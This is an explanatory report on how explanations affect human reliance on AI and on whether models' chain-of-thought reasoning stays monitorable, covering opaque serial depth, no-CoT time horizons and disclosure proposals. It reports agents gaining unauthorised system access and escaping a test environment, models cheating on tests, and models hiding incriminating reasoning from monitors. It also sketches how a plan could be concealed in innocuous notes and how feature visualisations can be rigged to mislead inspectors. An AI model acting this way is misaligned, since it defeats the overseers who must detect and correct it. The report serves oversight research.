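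*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. It used images of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained models to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the test on this task, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. In a photo of a single bird, a map has little to highlight except the bird. This shows that failing the 2018 test doesn't make a method useless everywhere, but a user still can't tell from one map whether it is informative.

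Researchers who propose new kinds of map still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to an image model that produces its own maps, and finds that they change greatly when the model's parameters are randomized. Passing the test shows that the maps depend on the parameters, but they may still have other faults.

### A feature visualisation that shows the wrong thing

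Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network whose feature visualisations had nothing to do with how it handled photos. They started with an ordinary image classifier and added a few units:

1. One existing unit responds to feathers and another to donuts.
2. A new unit detects whether the input is a photo or a synthetic image. This is easy, because a feature visualisation looks artificial from the first speck of noise to the finished picture.
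3. A final unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photo and the donut unit when it is synthetic.

A feature visualisation is a picture generated to show what a unit in a neural network responds to, but it can be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues made a unit that responds to feathers in every photo, yet its feature visualisation is a donut. With a small change, it could be the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer this way only lowered the network's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network almost the same picture without changing its accuracy. A company could therefore hide what its model does from an inspector who relied on such pictures. An inspector who graphed the feather unit's connections would at least see that it also receives signals from a second unit, which produces the donut.

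Feature visualisations can mislead even if nobody tampers with the network. In an ordinary classifier, the synthetic picture for "cat" should activate many of the same units as photos of cats. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those from cat photos only about as much as activations from photos of other things did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what these pictures can reveal. At best, they show which image makes a unit respond most and which makes it respond least. Suppose the highest response is 1 and the lowest is 0. Two units can share both extreme images, while one responds to a certain photo with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem says that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee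 a smaller error than

(highest response − lowest response) ÷ 2

The pictures may still suggest what a unit does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them together with real images to form ideas, but not to confirm them.

Dissatisfaction with such methods has since spread. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that checking a system's outputs is a more reliable route to trustworthy AI than explaining them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) instead kept the charts that five standard methods produce and had language models explain them in words. The 128 participants felt they understood the charts better with the text, which was part of why they also trusted the charts more. The experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions.

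### Chest X-rays with text, maps or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared words and pictures directly by counting how often each led people to the right answer. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, with some facts about the patient and a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia. They said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

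The participants saw only the AI's suggestion for 20 of the X-rays. For the other 60, they also saw a Grad-CAM map, a text explanation, or both, with 20 X-rays in each condition. The participants believed they were using four different AI models, but a single image classifier made every suggestion. A language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they sounded like a specialist's. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right, randomized the order of the conditions, and doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants.

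Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings measure accuracy about the X-ray but not faithfulness, since an explanation can correctly describe a lung without describing what led to the classifier's decision.

Afterwards the participants ranked the four versions, with 1 as the best:

| What came with the suggestion | Average rank | Share who ranked it first | Time per X-ray |
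|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 seconds |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 seconds |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 seconds |

They also judged the model with maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, though the two were equally accurate.

Over all the X-rays, none of the four versions led to significantly better diagnoses than the others. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and map together, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone. The most misleading texts were those that radiologists rated highly. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with one of these texts than when it came with no explanation. This may be because a text can correctly describe a hazy patch at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong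 disease. A reader who finds the patch may feel reassured and not question the diagnosis.

Text also helped in one situation, when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants with text then did 6.6 points better than those with maps, for much the same reason. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its explanation was in text, against an average of 63.8% for the other versions, and agreeing more often helps when the AI is right.

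The combination of text and map did best when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. It then beat the suggestion alone by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1, presumably because a map that points at the wrong part of the chest is a useful warning. But a hospital can't arrange for wrong suggestions to come with poor explanations. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, and the combination lowered it by 3.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding a map to the text is probably a modest improvement.

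### Preferences are a poor guide

Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians liked text but were misled by it. In an earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues (2021), lay and expert users had to work out how long a news article would take to read. They preferred graphical explanations but did better with text, according to the summary by Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*. In both studies, people's preferences were a poor guide to which format to use.

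Few of the trials test whether people actually understand an explanation rather than just feel that they do. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) looked for signs of actual understanding and found no advantage for written text. Participants understood more after a conversation in which they could ask questions, although they also heard more words and had another person's attention.

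Robbemond and colleagues measured how accurately 375 people judged statements from fact-checking websites, sorting the answers into four grades from "not credible" to "credible". Some participants had no help, and the others received an AI assessment in one of five forms, all with the same figures about how many web articles supported the statement and how reliable the sources were.

| Form of the AI's assessment | Statements graded correctly |
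|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio (the text read aloud) | 55.6% |

Charts alone were not significantly better than no help. Text may have had an advantage besides its form, because it stated the system's verdict while the charts gave only numbers. Participants' trust in the system did not depend on the form of the explanation.

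Explanations in words did well in this experiment, but the AI was always right because the researchers built its assessments from the true grades. Participants' accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth as they came to agree with the system. If the AI had made mistakes, the same growing agreement might have led participants to accept them.

### When fluent text comes with a wrong answer

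Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide it, as Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, make clear by reporting two other rates. One is how often people accept the AI's right answers, and the other is how often they replace its wrong answers with right ones. The AI in their main experiments was right 60% of the time, so

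accuracy = 0.6 × right answers accepted + 0.4 × wrong answers corrected

They used two kinds of problem, with 20 people in each group. One was a visual puzzle in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The other was logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam.

| Problem and what people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
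|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's answer and its text | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and its text | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and an expert's text | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, text and probabilities led to similar accuracy, but people with text corrected fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes. The groups were small, so that difference could be due to chance. Heat maps did not improve accuracy significantly either. In a separate test with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. When people also saw an explanation, either text or a heat map, their accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but they were more confident.

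On the LSAT questions, text clearly helped the most. People who read it accepted more of the AI's right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and scored higher than the AI, which got 60%. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so readers can compare a bad step in the explanation with the question itself. A written account of a grid of shapes is harder to compare with the grid. However, different models wrote the two sets of explanations, and the newer one wrote the LSAT set, so the task may not be the only cause. Even with the text, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

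*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial comparing text and pictures in the diagnosis of skin diseases. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026. The nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care doctors. They saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map, or an explanation by a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

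For the public, the text produced the largest gain when the AI was right, about 13% according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but it made people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the public also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Vague explanations are hard to refute because they make few claims that a person could check against the skin.

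The doctors did best with the prediction alone, and wrong advice affected them much less. Still, Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which having people commit to an answer first, and similar designs, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked these designs less.

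Pictures can mislead people too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that explained its decisions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations, which *AI Consilium* (2026) identifies as visual, did not help them notice the bias. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than mistakes in text, and that the two together can doubly mislead them. The evidence also suggests that people become more doubtful when the picture and the text conflict.

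That last effect may be unreliable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. Some participants saw what the AI concluded from each source. They followed the combined advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, but disagreement did not change their decisions. The researchers set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. Separately, text explanations made people more likely to accept good advice but did not help them catch bad advice.

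Not every experiment links over-reliance to the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted wrong advice about equally often under each explanation condition. Changing how an explanation is written may do little if people hardly read it. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether students would drop out of university, and gave them the same information as text, a bar chart or coloured highlights. One explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed this instruction. They had little reason to look, since the AI had agreed with their first answer. But an overseer who reads explanations only when in doubt will miss mistakes that both the overseer and the AI make.

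### From single decisions to long reasoning

Most participants in these experiments judged one image or one table of facts at a time, often in less than a minute, with a short explanation beside it. Someone overseeing an advanced model may have to read thousands of words of reasoning about a program or a proof. That kind of reasoning has no obvious equivalent to a heat map of a chest, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the overseer should have words or pictures. The most similar tasks were the LSAT questions and the arithmetic solutions that people judged in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, and in both the reader could test the steps.

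In the trials with X-rays, LSAT questions and used cars, the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong 25% to 40% of the time. If a model is wrong once in a thousand answers, people have much less reason to stay alert, and an experiment on over-reliance would need many more cases to include enough errors to study. The clinicians saw unintended mistakes from an imperfect classifier, and none of the trials involved a model trying to deceive its reader. Such a model could choose its words to suit whoever was checking.

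The finding that clinicians did best with a prediction alone is about what to show doctors, since all of the explanations were reports for users. It does not support having the model reason without words.

Replacing the human reader with another AI does not remove the problem, because a plausible explanation can mislead AI judges too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found this in tests of eight models, from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges of answers about images.

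## How much reasoning current models leave unwritten

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can easily miss whatever the model works out in its hidden states. To estimate how much that could be, researchers can count how many calculations the model's design lets it do in a row before it has to produce something readable, or they can test how hard a problem the finished model still solves when it must answer without writing anything first. The count needs only a description of the design, so a developer can do it before training starts. Outsiders have test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but no count.

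### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The obvious count is the number of layers, but people disagree about what a layer is, and some layers involve longer calculations than others. At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They treat the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or picking the larger. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of them matters:

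depth of a function = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute it, of (length of the circuit's longest path)

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 1,000 numbers takes ten steps, since each step halves how many are left. The definition excludes enormous circuits because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

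A model's opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable step to the next. An ordinary transformer produces a readable token at the end of every forward pass, which ends the unreadable path. A longer chain of thought therefore adds almost nothing to the model's opaque serial depth.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably hopeless, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues build one reasonable circuit and use its depth as an upper limit on the minimum depth. One example is Gemma 3 1B, a small open Google model with 26 layers and hidden states of 1,152 numbers. The longest path through one layer includes seven sums over 1,152 numbers (11 steps each), two over 256 numbers (8 each), one over 6,912 numbers (13), two over the tokens the layer can attend to, and 45 other steps. In 22 of the layers, each token can attend to only the nearest 512 tokens,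 so the two sums over tokens take 9 steps each. The other four layers cover the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, so these sums take 15 steps each.

```
22 local layers:   22 × (45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 18)  =  3,718
4 global layers:    4 × (45 + 77 + 16 + 13 + 30)  =    724
reading in a token and scoring the next one       =     48
total                                             =  4,490
```

If Gemma ran its 26 layers twice before picking each token, the part for the layers would double. The same arithmetic gives these depths for some imaginary variants:

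| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 26 layers, run once | 4,490 |
| 13 layers, run twice | 4,490 |
| 26 layers, run twice | 8,932 |
| 26 layers, with 1,000 vectors in place of written steps | about 4.5 million |

Looping makes a model deeper only if the developer doesn't reduce the number of layers to match. Even one extra run through all the layers adds little depth compared with a long chain of Coconut's vectors. Making an ordinary model bigger also adds little depth. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as this one, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high.

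### Which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a firmer rule. They work mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and count a step as readable if it meets three conditions:

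- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Practically every possible output got its meaning from that early training or has a meaning that people can state. This excludes Coconut's vectors and the 64 new tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat the output as some other kind of data. This excludes a system that turns its hidden states into ordinary words and back again just to get around the rule.

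In some designs, the model feeds back a weighted blend of several tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blend as readable because it consists of tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends when it learned from text.

Sheffield and colleagues' rule also ignores most later training. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable. They accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training, but a low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

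An earlier version of their work, which Redwood Research published in September, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂(size of hidden state) + log₂(length of text) + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. With Gemma's dimensions, and with every layer reading the whole text, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, or 3,952 if the layers run twice. The totals are lower than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' because a single operation can do more, so comparisons between models make sense only under the same rules. By Redwood's count, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and depths have grown slowly in recent years. The count has at least one known flaw, which is that it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long runs of tiny calculations that Redwood does not consider worrying.

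A model's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence without writing anything down, but two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much they accomplish with those steps.

### Measuring ability in human minutes

The no-CoT time horizon measures how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. A researcher collects problems, estimates how long each would take a person, and has the model answer without a chain of thought (CoT). The horizon is the human working time at which the model solves half the problems. It indicates how hard those problems are, and the model itself may need only seconds to answer.

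*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis from September 2026, used 37 sets of questions from an earlier project called *Think Fast*. They range from school arithmetic and crosswords to detecting sabotage in code. In 31 sets the model gives a short answer, and in the other six it writes something longer, such as a program. Astra was told to begin with its final answer and not to plan or check, and the records showed essentially no hidden reasoning tokens. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain, so the range of plausible time horizons also allows for errors in them.

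Before fitting a curve, the researchers correct for guessing. On a question with four options, for example, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% counts as 50%. They give every set of questions equal weight and fit a curve that falls as the human time rises. It can be written as

share solved = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon and s sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the share is one half. In one fit for Astra, h was 18.7 minutes and s was 0.554, so Astra would solve about 80% of problems that take a person a minute and a half and 34% of those that take an hour. Because the curve is shallow, a horizon of about 20 minutes does not mean that the model can reliably solve all shorter problems.

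### The case of GPT-6 Astra

According to Hashim, The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping, citing an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" but did not deny that the model uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

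The report and the reply can both be true. Redwood gives the example of replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice, which leaves the depth about the same. Pachocki's figure rules out a model that reasons through hundreds of vectors in a row, since that would multiply the depth by hundreds. But it is consistent with a doubling, which Redwood estimates would equal years of growth in ordinary models. OpenAI gave a ratio without the depth of either model, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual depths.

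OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have also shown that recent models can sometimes evade monitors.

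OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor and has given a rough limit on its depth, but it has not confirmed that the model is looped or that looping made it harder to monitor. Redwood says the cause of the drop in monitorability is unclear, though it thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

### How long is Astra's horizon?

In September, AISI estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's new estimate for Astra is about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for the models it had tested earlier. These figures estimate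 how long strong students in mathematics competitions would need to solve the problems.

| Estimate | Problems | Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, September | Mathematics | 30 minutes | |
| AISI, December | Mathematics | About 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |
| Independent analysis, September | 37 varied sets | Probably 15–40 minutes | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) |

The independent estimate is the least certain, because many of its problems were too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. The basic fit to the short-answer questions gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but the plausible range ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the tests, because too few problems were hard enough to lower Astra's success rate.

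The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would solve none of them. That lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Other assumptions about the imaginary problems gave typical results between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. When a reader objected that the fitted curve didn't predict those zeros, one of the researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when a model solves nearly everything, and admitted that the fix was "not super principled". Removing the sets that were too easy, instead of adding imaginary ones, gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out Astra's best results.

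A single figure also obscures large differences between tasks. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each set of tasks, only 16 sets gave a usable horizon. These horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from a model's actions, and the middle values were only two or three minutes. The horizon for competition mathematics was 24 minutes, reasonably close to AISI's September figure, so the agreement between the estimates may come largely from a subject in which Astra is unusually strong.

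The comparison with earlier models is on firmer ground, because it doesn't depend on imaginary problems. These are the shares of answers that two OpenAI models got right without written reasoning:

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles about patterns in grids) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
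| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

On the test, Astra had a different instruction from the other model and one attempt per question instead of eight. The researchers don't think these differences affected the results much.

### Memory or calculation

Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, and recalling an answer could look like half an hour of unwritten work. The short-answer questions come from public collections, and the independent analysis doesn't include a check for contamination. The risk is highest for published mathematics and science questions. A model is less likely to have memorised chains of look-ups, in which each answer determines where to look next, because a program can generate new ones at will. Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake.

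Another experiment suggests that Astra was calculating on at least some of the mathematics problems. The researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, which gave no information about the problem, and Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. A model that had memorised the answers should gain little from this. The extra tokens probably helped by giving Astra more positions at which to calculate before answering.

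Wei and colleagues, and later Lanham and colleagues, found that rows of dots did not help the models they tested, so the ability to benefit from filler may be newer. Opaque serial depth hardly changes even though the model solves more problems, because the added numbers let the model do more calculations in parallel but barely lengthen the longest chain.

### Whether unwritten thoughts add up

An AI agent may run for hours and produce many thousands of tokens. A commenter on the independent analysis worried that an agent able to do 30 minutes' worth of human work without notes could do this repeatedly and so make a long secret plan. The commenter thought even four minutes was enough for a person to decide to look for a way to escape. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning if the developer's monitoring is competent.

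By Redwood's count, a whole run has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass, as long as the model passes its results on in words. This also holds for a looped model that keeps only text between tokens, although each of its forward passes is deeper. Astra could therefore do many separate pieces of unwritten reasoning, and later pieces could use some of the hidden states from earlier ones. But it could not join them into one very long chain without writing something along the way.

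What a model writes down might be short and look harmless. It might write "check the backup settings first" as part of a plan worked out in its hidden states, then continue the plan when it reads those words back. A monitor would see the sentence but might not see the reason for it. The limit on unwritten reasoning makes long secret reasoning harder, but a plan would need fewer such sentences as models become able to reason for longer without writing.

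### Looping, pretraining or training pressure

Greater depth could explain Astra's results. So could better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, or later training that taught the model to control what it writes in its chain of thought. In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI examined these influences using two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the contents of one.

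Models with lower perplexity after pretraining have been found to reason better without notes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without notes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

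The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes sense, because people leave many steps out of what they write. To predict the total on a bill, for instance, a model has to use its hidden states to add up the items. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and the ability to reason without writing steps down improve together, and argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect. If that is right, pretraining would make models able to do more unwritten reasoning even without looped architectures, since its purpose is to lower perplexity.

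But steady progress in pretraining does not easily explain why Astra's ability appeared so suddenly. *Think Fast* had predicted, from results up to April 2026, that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have got there within months. OpenAI may have made an unusually large advance in pretraining, but a change in architecture would also explain the jump.

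Astra improved most on causal reasoning and chains of look-ups, which offers some support for greater depth, since extra depth should help with tasks that require consecutive steps. In the small-model experiments by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, looping also produced a large gain on nested calculations done without notes. But Astra improved by only six points on Sudoku, which also needs many consecutive steps. A fair test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with equal perplexity, both without written reasoning. For Astra, this would require a second version of the model, which only OpenAI could build.

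Training pressure probably explains a different part of the fall in monitorability. A model with a longer horizon needs to write less, but greater control over its writing also lets it leave out more of what it would otherwise have written. Astra's later training could therefore have made it tend to leave out incriminating information even if its horizon had stayed the same.

The evidence on how training affects models' control over their chains of thought is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that control was low in all the leading models it tested and that more training after pretraining reduced it. By November, the company had found that such training can also increase it. The effect may depend on what the training rewards and which texts it uses. If so, a developer could change the effect without making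 the model less capable. Developers would find it much harder to give up lower perplexity, because it improves a model at almost everything else.

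## Arguments and proposals about which form to require

Keeping a model's reasoning readable could mean giving up a better design, and people disagree about whether that is worth it. Some want companies to keep reasoning in words even if this makes their models weaker. Others would accept hidden reasoning if companies disclosed how much of it their designs allow. OpenAI's chief scientist expects written reasoning to become less useful to monitors and wants new monitors that also read hidden states. Researchers who work on latent reasoning think it could be the better technology.

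### Keeping the reasoning in words

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues argued that the most dangerous tasks are likely to leave a written trace. To sabotage a project or copy its own parameters to an outside server unnoticed, a model would probably have to plan more steps than it could manage without notes. Notes help in milder cases too. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating, and researchers have learned from notes that a test was faulty or that a model knew it was being tested.

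Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For instance, if a model's written reasoning became harder to follow partway through training, the developer might release an earlier version. The Frontier Model Forum says a company might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Neither group says what a company should do when the gain in capability is large.

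In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more firmly, on grounds of accountability, that progress in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They were writing after a summer in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini had also broken out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

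An investigator looking into such a case needs to know whether the agent meant to break in or was following a badly worded instruction. The record of its actions may look the same either way. Its notes could show which it was, and whether the company had a chance to notice in time. When courts decide what people knew and intended, they rely heavily on what those people wrote to each other.

But notes only help if they contain the relevant thoughts and somebody reads them. Marcus (2026) says in *Red Alert* that OpenAI itself admitted better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is a reason to keep models monitorable, but it also suggests that companies don't always monitor them as well as they could. Notes could also mislead an investigator by leaving out the real reason for an action, as many did in the hint experiments.

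Korbak and colleagues, though they favor checkable reasoning, also point out that a strict promise to leave chains of thought alone would rule out training that corrects a model's reasoning directly. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some such training could make models much safer. They therefore recommend weighing monitorability against other considerations instead of protecting it unconditionally.

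### Disclosing how much is hidden

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would leave companies free to build models that reason in hidden states, but not to do so unnoticed. Each company would:

- report the opaque serial depth of its general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier
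- share its evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests
- publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it trades performance against monitorability.

A company could report its model's depth without revealing the design by giving it as a multiple of some public model's depth. An outside evaluator could check the figure by interviewing employees, and employees would have a way to report a false figure. If one company reported 1.5 times the public model's depth and another reported 300 times, outsiders would know that the second company's model could do a very long calculation without writing anything down, though they still wouldn't know how either model worked.

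Measuring depth alone could miss cases where several copies of a model exchange hidden states in a way that adds little depth but lets them coordinate without words. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing how much a new method improves a model with and without a chain of thought. Suppose a ten-point gain on a general capability index has usually come with a six-point gain on the same index without written reasoning. A new method that added ten points with written reasoning and fifteen without it would stand out.

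The proposal also includes stress tests, in which testers give a model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and try to get it to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. They start with a simple prompt, then improve it, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. The training matters because a model that is only prompted might do badly on purpose.

Disclosure sets no limit, so a company could publish a depth of 300 and carry on. The forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes two limits. One is that companies should use a model internally only if it fails to get sophisticated sabotage past a monitor, even when testers try hard to help it. The monitor could use whatever tools the company has for reading hidden states. This rule doesn't favour either form of reasoning, since a company that failed the test could make the notes readable again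 or improve its tools.

The other idea is to rule out certain architectures before training starts. Its supporter points out that a company tests the finished model after spending a lot of money and effort on it. The results will be open to interpretation, and everyone involved will have a reason to interpret them favourably. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, while notes can reveal others.

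Waiting for evidence could also take too long. Suppose the no-CoT time horizon starts at ten minutes for both ordinary models and a new architecture, but doubles every year for ordinary models and every six months for the new architecture. After half a year the horizons would be 14 and 20 minutes, a difference that could easily fall within the uncertainty of the estimates. After two years they would be 40 and 160 minutes, and by then the company might have built everything around the new design.

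The person who proposed the first idea replied that it is easier to get a company to drop an architecture once there is clear evidence against it. That is true if the evidence arrives in time, but the example shows why it might not. Another participant doubted that anyone could define "neuralese" precisely enough for a binding rule. Redwood Research's definition of opaque serial depth largely answers this objection. A limit on depth is also compatible with a test of the finished model, and the supporter of the architectural rule would like both.

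### Preparing for written reasoning to weaken

Pachocki, who signed the 2025 paper, wrote in September 2026 that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Besides the blurred line between private reasoning and supervised messages, he says that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing it down. Neither trend depends on a new architecture, so a ban on latent reasoning would not stop them. This is the best argument for developing other ways to monitor models even if every company keeps its models' reasoning in words.

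Pachocki wants to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals and combine them with monitoring of the text. He also thinks OpenAI may find ways to make chains of thought more monitorable again. Meanwhile, he expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. He calls for independent auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing.

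The UK AI Security Institute had given a similar warning in May. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from leading AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and also drew on published research and the institute's internal analysis. They considered five sources of evidence about a model:

- its behaviour
- its chain of thought
- its hidden states and internal circuits
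- the design of its memory
- training that encourages it to be honest.

For each one, they asked what overseers rely on, how it could deteriorate, and what developers could do to preserve it. They concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". They recommended that developers track and report such changes, design models so oversight stays possible, and invest in newer methods as a fallback.

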